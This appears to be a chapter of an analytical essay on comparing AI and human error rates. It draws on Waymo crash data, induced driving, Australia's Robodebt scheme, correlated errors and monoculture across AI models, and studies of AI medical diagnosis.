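Increased use can quickly cancel out a small reduction in the error rate. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, gives the example of self-driving cars that are 20% safer but lead to 30% more driving. Total crashes would then rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

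The table assumes that AI takes over all the old work. If people still do some of it, the displacement ratio matters again. If AI's error rate is 80% lower, the break-even ratio is 0.2.

### Waymo's crash rates

Driverless cars have the best data on error rates of any AI system, mostly because Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

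| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

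The benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison for a robotaxi, because nearly every vehicle it collides with belongs to someone else.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74% and the break-even exposure from 5.6 times to 3.8 times. Some adjustment is necessary because Waymo has to report every injury crash and human drivers often don't, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities.

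The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

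The overall result averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. Both studies could be right, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash. If a city relied on the 35% figure, replacing human driving with Waymo's would allow only 54% more driving before the total number of crashes returned to its original level.

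IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Regulators can therefore learn very little about Waymo's competitors from its record. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants the regulator to make every company publish its mileage.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan quoted by Zipper, objects to Waymo's comparison because the company has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less and decides what information to release. The benchmark leaves out freeways, which partly answers the first objection, and IIHS and Waymo agree on injury crashes, which partly answers the second. Liu and Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, also point out that Waymo keeps changing its software. An average over several years may not describe the version now on the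 road.

Koopman also objects that Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its crashes cause fewer injuries even if it drives no better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal crash reports from all the companies that file them. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference.

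Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% less common, so empty cars can explain only a modest part of Waymo's advantage.

Death rates are harder to compare because there have been so few deaths. When Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, 127 million miles would produce two or more deaths nearly half the time by chance alone. Raifman's calculation also repeats the mistake of comparing crashes with crashed vehicles, because the national figure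 counts a death in a two-car collision once, against the miles of both cars. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of death rates will need about 2 billion miles.

### How much more people travel

Part of the case that driverless cars will increase driving comes from experiments in which the transport researcher Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave families chauffeurs, because researchers cannot yet give them a driverless car to keep. Like an advanced driverless car, a chauffeur lets everyone in the household do something else on the way and can run errands without them. In the first trial, 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area had a chauffeur for a week, and the researchers tracked their travel during that week and the weeks before and after. With a chauffeur, their car mileage rose considerably and they made more trips, especially long ones and ones in the evening. Harb had expected miles to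 increase by about 20% or 30%, according to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*.

A larger trial followed with 43 households around Sacramento. *Glimpse of the Future* explains that the researchers recruited them from an existing travel survey and chose them to vary in how much they drove, where they lived and whether they had difficulty getting around. Most had 60 hours of chauffeur service over one week. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* reports that trips rose by 25% and miles driven by 60%. The chauffeur was alone in the car on 85% of the extra trips, and these trips produced over half of the extra miles.

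If a household's car has Waymo's injury crash rate and drives 60% further, its injury crashes fall by 72% instead of 82%. With the 68% reduction that IIHS found for police-reportable crashes, those crashes fall by 49%. With the 35% reduction in San Francisco, crashes rise by 4%. So the extra driving leaves most of Waymo's overall advantage, but it could cancel the advantage of a less capable system, or of the same system in a difficult city.

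The 60% is only a rough guide. The service was free and new, which probably encouraged people to use it more. On the other hand, a family that owned a driverless car for ten years might well move further from work, which nobody would do after one week with a chauffeur. He and colleagues cite a projection that autonomous services could increase miles driven by up to 60%, which is no more certain. Waymo points to studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce the miles driven.

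### What a robotaxi trip replaces

A robotaxi company sells single trips rather than taking over a household's driving, and each trip may replace a drive, a taxi ride, a train journey or no trip at all. *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) gives the usual summary of Waymo's record, though the 841 are injury crashes rather than injuries. Waymo multiplies its mileage by the human crash rate, which gives 1,023 crashes, and subtracts the 182 it had. This assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every one of those miles.

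In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars may have been driving in areas the company is preparing to serve.

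The table shows how many crashes Waymo has prevented or added under different assumptions about what its trips replaced. It applies the latest share of miles with a rider, 52%, to Waymo's whole record.

| Human driving replaced | Displacement ratio | Change in injury crashes | Change in serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Waymo mile | 1 | −841 | −55 |
| Every mile with a rider | 0.52 | −351 | −27 |
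| Half the miles with a rider | 0.26 | −85 | −12 |
| A quarter of the miles with a rider | 0.13 | +49 | −5 |
| None | 0 | +182 | +3 |

The first row is reasonable if every passenger would otherwise have called a human-driven taxi, since taxis also drive around empty between fares. Waymo says its service is comparable to human ride-hailing. The second row fits passengers who would have driven themselves.

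However, some passengers would otherwise have taken the train, so their robotaxi trips neither spare them a human driver's mistakes nor take a human-driven car off the road. Clewlow and Mishra (2017), in *Disruptive Transportation*, surveyed users of human-driven ride-hailing in American cities and estimated that 49% to 61% of trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not otherwise have happened. If robotaxi trips are similar and the other 39% to 51% replaced people driving themselves, Waymo has prevented between 26 and 90 injury crashes instead of 841. To avoid a net increase in injury crashes, about a third of the miles with a rider have to replace human driving, while a tenth is enough to avoid a net increase in serious injuries.

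Waymo's advantage therefore holds under quite pessimistic assumptions, but the margin on ordinary injuries is much smaller than the 82% suggests. On the IIHS rate for all police-reportable crashes, the advantage holds only if at least about 60% of the miles with a rider replace human driving, and it is hard to be confident that they do. These calculations leave out effects in both directions. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of walking is no longer at risk as a pedestrian, but human drivers may crash into the extra cars on the road.

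Waymo responds that its service could increase crashes only if total driving rose by more than 80%. If robotaxis did all the driving, total miles could rise by about 460% at Waymo's rate before injury crashes returned to their old level. But robotaxis do only a small part of the driving, so their miles have to be compared with the miles they replace. Suppose people in a city drive 1,000 million miles a year and robotaxis replace 10 million of them. Injury crashes return to their old level once the robotaxis drive about 56 million miles, although total driving in the city has risen by less than 5%.

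### Robodebt

People can only travel so much in a day, but a government office can use software to send almost any number of letters. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency automates decisions, makes more of them and removes the checks. The software followed a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, and it did not use AI.

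The scheme looked for people who had received too much welfare. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real earnings. If the average was higher than the person's declared earnings, and the person did not supply evidence to the contrary, the agency demanded money back.

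For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $500 every fortnight. Under a simple invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software would conclude that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She would get a demand for $2,600 that she does not owe.

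Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches between the two sets of records and could ask employers for payslips. They did around 20,000 of these reviews a year. By the government's widely quoted figures, the automated system was starting around 20,000 a week by late 2016, about 52 times as many. To keep the number of false debts the same, the agency would have had to cut its error rate by 98%. Instead it dropped the main check and left it to people to find payslips, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier.

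The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), in its *Report*, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In a class action over the scheme, the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The error rate and the volume both rose because staff no longer checked payslips. Those checks had prevented mistakes, and the staff time they took had limited the number of reviews. An agency that replaces staff with an AI system could remove the same limit on volume, even if the system is much more accurate than Robodebt's arithmetic. If the system made 90% fewer errors per decision but 52 times as many decisions, it would still make about five times as many errors in total.

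### Who suffers the remaining errors

Robodebt's false debts fell unevenly, because averaging income gave the right answer for people who earned the same wage all year but went wrong for students, casual workers and people who had moved in and out of jobs. An overall error rate would not have shown this difference. The averaging also went wrong in the same way for all of these people, a problem that "Errors with a common cause" discusses.

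Driverless cars also have a different mix of errors from people. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, and those involving a single vehicle are 97% below, but rear-end crashes are only 48% below. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. Jang found that the driverless car seldom hit the other vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal.

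Robotaxis make some errors that people would hardly ever make. Zipper lists robotaxis that drove into flood water and through a police operation where officers had drawn their guns. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The worst case came in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. A human driver would probably have stopped there, but the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it drove to the kerb.

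Researchers who study decisions to deploy AI call a bad decision that happens only because somebody used AI a *counterfactual miss*. A good decision that happens only because of the AI is a *counterfactual hit*. Suppose humans get 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong and an AI gets 20 wrong. If 10 cases are in both groups, the AI has saved 90 people from an error and caused 10 new errors. With the same totals, the number of new errors could be anywhere from 0 to 20. If all 20 were new, the AI would have saved 100 people and harmed 20 others.

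People deciding whether to use an AI may care far more about the errors it introduces than the ones it prevents. The 10 people harmed by new errors can complain and sue, while the 90 who were spared will probably never know that anything would have gone wrong. A manager who considers a new error more than nine times as bad as an avoided one will reject the system, even though it prevents four-fifths of all errors. Two common biases make rejection more likely. Experts tend to overestimate how often they would have been right, and the right answer looks obvious in hindsight, so the AI gets blamed for some errors that people would have made anyway.

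If the manager refuses the AI, more people are harmed than if the manager accepts it. Before anybody knows who will be in a crash, everyone who uses the roads has good reason to prefer the system that causes fewer crashes. This is probably the best answer to the 10, and the evidence for Waymo supports it fairly well, at least per mile. Waymo has 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, so people outside the cars benefit too.

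That answer holds only if the risk falls for the people who end up harmed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases concern people with ordinary records and 100 concern people with unusual ones, and human staff get 10% wrong in each group. If the AI makes 8 errors in the large group and 12 in the small one, the total falls from 100 to 20. But people with unusual records now face a 12% risk instead of 10%, and the benefit to everyone else gives them no reason to accept the higher risk. Comparing errors within each group would reveal the increase, if the groups are large enough to measure.

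Even when everybody's risk falls, a lower total justifies using the system but doesn't determine what the company owes a person the system has hurt. Cruise and General Motors paid the pedestrian in San Francisco a settlement of roughly $10 million, and an average crash rate would not have been a reasonable substitute for that payment.

A lower error rate is an even weaker defense when the AI does work that no human would have done. If an empty robotaxi hits a cyclist on a trip that no human would have made, comparing it with a human driver on the same trip is irrelevant, because without the robotaxi there would have been no car there.

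## Errors with a common cause

An error rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or together. The fourth premise is that total harm is the sum of independent single harms. This is roughly right for a thousand clerks, who misread different files on different days, but less accurate for a thousand copies of one model, because if one copy misreads a file, the others probably will too.

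Statisticians describe the difference with the *pairwise correlation*, ρ, between errors. If ρ is 0, an error in one decision has no bearing on any other. If ρ is 1, either every decision is wrong or none is. For n decisions that each have a probability p of being wrong, the average number of errors is n × p whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is:

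n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square bracket is the variance of independent errors. Each pair of decisions with positively correlated errors adds to the total variance, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of decisions, so a small ρ can have a large effect. A system that makes 1,000 decisions with a 2% error rate averages 20 errors whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) depends heavily on ρ.

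| Pairwise correlation | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

The number of errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 44 means that many batches have hardly any errors and a few have a great many. The beta-binomial distribution is a common model for correlated errors. With a ρ of 0.1, it gives no errors in about 42% of batches and more than 40 in about 15%. An appeals office that can correct 40 errors a month would therefore fall behind about one month in seven, whereas it would almost never fall behind if the errors were independent.

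If each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the expected total harm is the same in every row and the per-task comparison still holds. Correlation matters when errors occur faster than people can deal with them, or when people rely on a second decision-maker to be right when the first is wrong.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the replies.

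During San Francisco's December power outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cited three events that directly affected the fire department's response. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis.

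Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It is sensible for a single car to stop and ask, but the trouble came when hundreds did so on the same afternoon and had to wait for the same staff. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the power cut, which also held up human drivers, but none of those drivers had to wait for permission from a control room. Average crash rates don't include stalls like these, because a car that stops without hitting anything hasn't crashed.

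A similar failure hit Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars stopped in traffic, some on elevated roads with passengers inside, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries. Baidu suspended the service in the city for about four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes the incident as a large-scale cloud failure, but Baidu still had not disclosed the exact cause by September.

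### The same applicant, rejected everywhere

Suppose every large employer in a city buys the same software to screen job applications. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. The algorithm may handle an unexpected event badly, but they showed that employers can end up with worse staff even if nothing unusual happens.

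In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild assumptions, they proved that for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would make better hires on average with their own recruiters.

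An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the candidates correctly half the time and at random otherwise, while an algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and at random otherwise. If both firms use recruiters, their hires are worth 6.35 on average. If only one switches to the algorithm, it gets 6.47. If both switch, each gets 6.33, but neither switches back because it would then get only 6.31. When both use the algorithm and it puts the wrong person first, the firm that picks second has to choose from the rest of the same bad list, whereas a second recruiter might still spot the best candidate.

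The loss here is under half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks correctly more than about 54% of the time. So monoculture can cancel a small advantage in accuracy but not a larger one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of a hiring market. It also sets a limit on the loss and concludes that the overall risk does not seem grave in markets of that kind.

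Rejected applicants may have more to lose from shared errors than the firms do. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for cases in which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, both would wrongly refuse the same 1%. If both wrongly refuse the same 5%, the measure is 5.

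They tested this on credit and census data by training models for several prediction tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so comparing them would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on one shared foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. In the image tests, the models trained from scratch failed the same people most often.

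Different human recruiters also reject the same people, since many share the same prejudices. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant rejected by one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none, and if every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the ideal share isn't zero.

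Counting interviews also exaggerates the damage, because a firm that can't hire its first choice will go down its list. In a second simulation, 30 firms filled one job each from 60 applicants, so the same number of people found work whichever models the firms used. Sharing one model helped the successful applicants, who got several offers and could take the one they liked best. But the firms hired fewer of the applicants whom people had rated highest. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

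### How alike the mistakes are

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so employers who buy several may still not avoid monoculture. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are nearly right, which makes better models more likely to choose them.

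In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models for back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model contributed as much to its prediction markets as about 1.4 independent forecasters.

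The bracket in the variance formula also gives this "effective" number of independent judges: n judges are worth n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Here ρ compares different judges on the same case, whereas for the 1,000 decisions it compared errors on different cases, and either can be high without the other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent judges. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, which favours the human panel because a mistake that most people make didn't count as an error.

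*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors, shown in the table below, is much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical between human forecasters. The models' figure is hard to interpret because the paper calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so any two cautious forecasters will appear to make similar errors.

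Tests that include both people and models are more useful for comparing AI with the human alternative. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models to tell real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes from AI-generated ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a model and groups of three people were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. The table gives the correlations between errors. The tests used different measures, so only figures in the same row are closely comparable.

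| Source | Task | Copies of one model | Different models | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Forecasts | 0.68 | | |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | | 0.39 | |
| Spiro | Forecasts | | 0.77 | |
| Tan and colleagues | Fake photographs | | 0.66–0.84 | 0.26–0.34 |
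| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | AI safety judgments | | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Tan and colleagues' models detected only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators, so a court would have learned very little by asking a second model to check the first. The people did no better than chance on those images, but their mistakes were different.

Some of this agreement may arise because everyone tends to fail the hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers. After it allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the paper had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared flaw looks like a hard question. When it analysed OpenAI's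 models alone, the correlation almost vanished, and it returned as models from other companies were added.

An organisation choosing between AI and people needs to know whether people fail on the same cases as the models, but not why the models agree. If people do fail on the same cases, replacing them with a model doesn't make shared failures more common. The last two rows of the table suggest that the overlap is only partial, so a human check can catch mistakes that a second model would miss.

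### Repairing a fault everywhere

Engineers can repair a shared fault in every copy at once, which is impossible with a thousand people's separate mistakes. After the power cut, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about regional outages so that the cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. No city could retrain all its drivers that quickly, and it would also have to teach new drivers every year.

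Fixing a shared fault can make up for a very bad month. Suppose an office of clerks makes 20 errors every month, or 240 a year. An AI system makes 5 in a normal month and 200 in one bad month, after which engineers fix the fault. It makes 255 errors in its first year, slightly more than the clerks, but only 60 in each later year if nothing else goes wrong.

Waymo cars have also got stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026 dozens of them got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither incident involved a power cut, so the December repair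 may have worked. An update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once.

A fault gets fixed only if somebody notices it and is willing to fix it. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is easy to notice, but an employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out, and a second model may well make the same mistake. The Australian government could have dropped the single averaging rule behind Robodebt's false debts at any time, but the scheme ran for four years.

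## Which human is the right comparison

The fifth premise is that the comparison uses the human the AI actually replaces. Analysts can easily get this wrong with health and legal advice, because the people who ask for it differ so much in whom else they could have asked. An AI that answers medical questions may replace a specialist, a family doctor, a pharmacist or a web search.

There are four possible baselines:

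- *The expert* is the best help anyone could get, such as a neurologist for an unexplained seizure.
- *The average practitioner* is a typical member of the profession, such as a family doctor.
- *The person actually available* is whoever the user could reach in time and afford. In a village that may be a nurse, and at a courthouse it may be a volunteer at the help desk.
- *No help* means that the user decides alone, perhaps after a web search. ("Misuse: marginal risk and a moving baseline" covers the use of this baseline in assessing dangerous knowledge.)

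Suppose people who follow an AI's advice make the wrong decision in 30 of 100 cases. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Baseline | Wrong decisions per 100 cases | Change if people follow the AI instead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | +20 |
| Average practitioner | 25 | +5 |
| Person actually available | 45 | −15 |
| No help | 65 | −35 |

The AI's advice is worse than an expert's but far better than none, so its total effect depends on who uses it. If, without the AI, 50 of 100 users would have had no help, 15 would have seen the person available, 25 an average practitioner and 10 an expert, they would have made about 46 wrong decisions, compared with 30 with the AI. If instead 10 would have had no help, 10 would have seen the person available, 40 an average practitioner and 40 an expert, they would have made 25 wrong decisions without the AI, so using it adds five.

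Advice also differs from driving when there is no human to replace. A trip that isn't made can't cause a crash, but a man with chest pain has to decide whether to call an ambulance even if nobody advises him. AI advice can therefore replace a worse decision even when it displaces no professional's work and the displacement ratio is zero.

### Doctors and an AI on simulated cases

The largest recent claims for AI diagnosis compare it with the average practitioner. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as choosing tests and challenging the leading diagnosis. Reuters reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

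In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals findings only on request. If the file doesn't mention a test that the doctor or AI orders, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

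For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They barred the doctors from looking anything up, since the original cases are online. The doctors got 19.9% of cases right, while MAI-DxO got about 80%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the *Science* version, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Letting doctors look things up, as they do at work, cut the AI's score from nearly four times theirs to a little over twice.

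The *Science* study also included more typical cases from emergency departments. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study that gave an OpenAI model patients' profiles and histories from emergency care and counted the diagnoses that were correct or close to correct.

| Cases | Doctors correct | AI correct | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% | 78% |
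| Complex cases, doctors with references | 36% | 83% | 73% |
| Typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 62% |
| Emergency cases, separate study | 55% | 67% | 27% |

The AI's advantage is smaller on more ordinary cases, though the last row is for a different AI system and a looser definition of a correct answer. With an error rate 27% lower than the doctors', the AI would make as many errors as they did if it made only about 36% more diagnoses than they did.

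The doctors in the *Science* study had no specialist team to consult. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, so the test asked generalists to finish work that they would normally pass on. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team. Somebody eventually solved each published case, probably with help from colleagues and laboratories. Specialists wouldn't necessarily score 100%, since a journal is unlikely to print a case that nobody solved. Still, since people did solve these cases, Microsoft's title for its announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes well beyond a comparison with generalists.

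The journal cases included no healthy patients either, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about a cough and 10 of them have something serious. The doctor recognises five of the serious cases and wrongly suspects serious illness in 2% of the others, about 20 people. An AI recognises nine but wrongly suspects serious illness in 5% of the others, about 50. It finds four more sick patients and sends 30 more people for unnecessary scans. That may be a good trade, but a test that includes only sick patients would miss the 30 extra scans.

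Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and physicians will assess them independently. The study would use real patients instead of artificial ones, but it would still compare the system with doctors at a Boston hospital. That comparison would not fit a patient who lives two hours from the nearest doctor.

Some tests of medical AI have no human baseline. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes one in which medical students graded 21 models on 29 standard cases, using the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A patient choosing between a model and a doctor would also need to know how well doctors do at this.

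### Members of the public with a chatbot

MAI-DxO received a clear clinical finding every time it requested one. Someone using a chatbot at home has to work out which symptoms matter, describe them, and then decide how to act on the reply.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this. In 2024 they gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented scenarios each, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed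 the relevant conditions. Most of the control group relied on a web search or their own knowledge, so the baseline was mostly people without a doctor's help.

When Bean and colleagues gave the models the whole medical scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, but it still named one less than half the time.

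The models working alone easily beat people with a web search, but people using the models did not. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added to it later in only seven of those. The models could also be inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the same model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

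Further errors arose in the replies to users. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Users then had to choose among them, and their final lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

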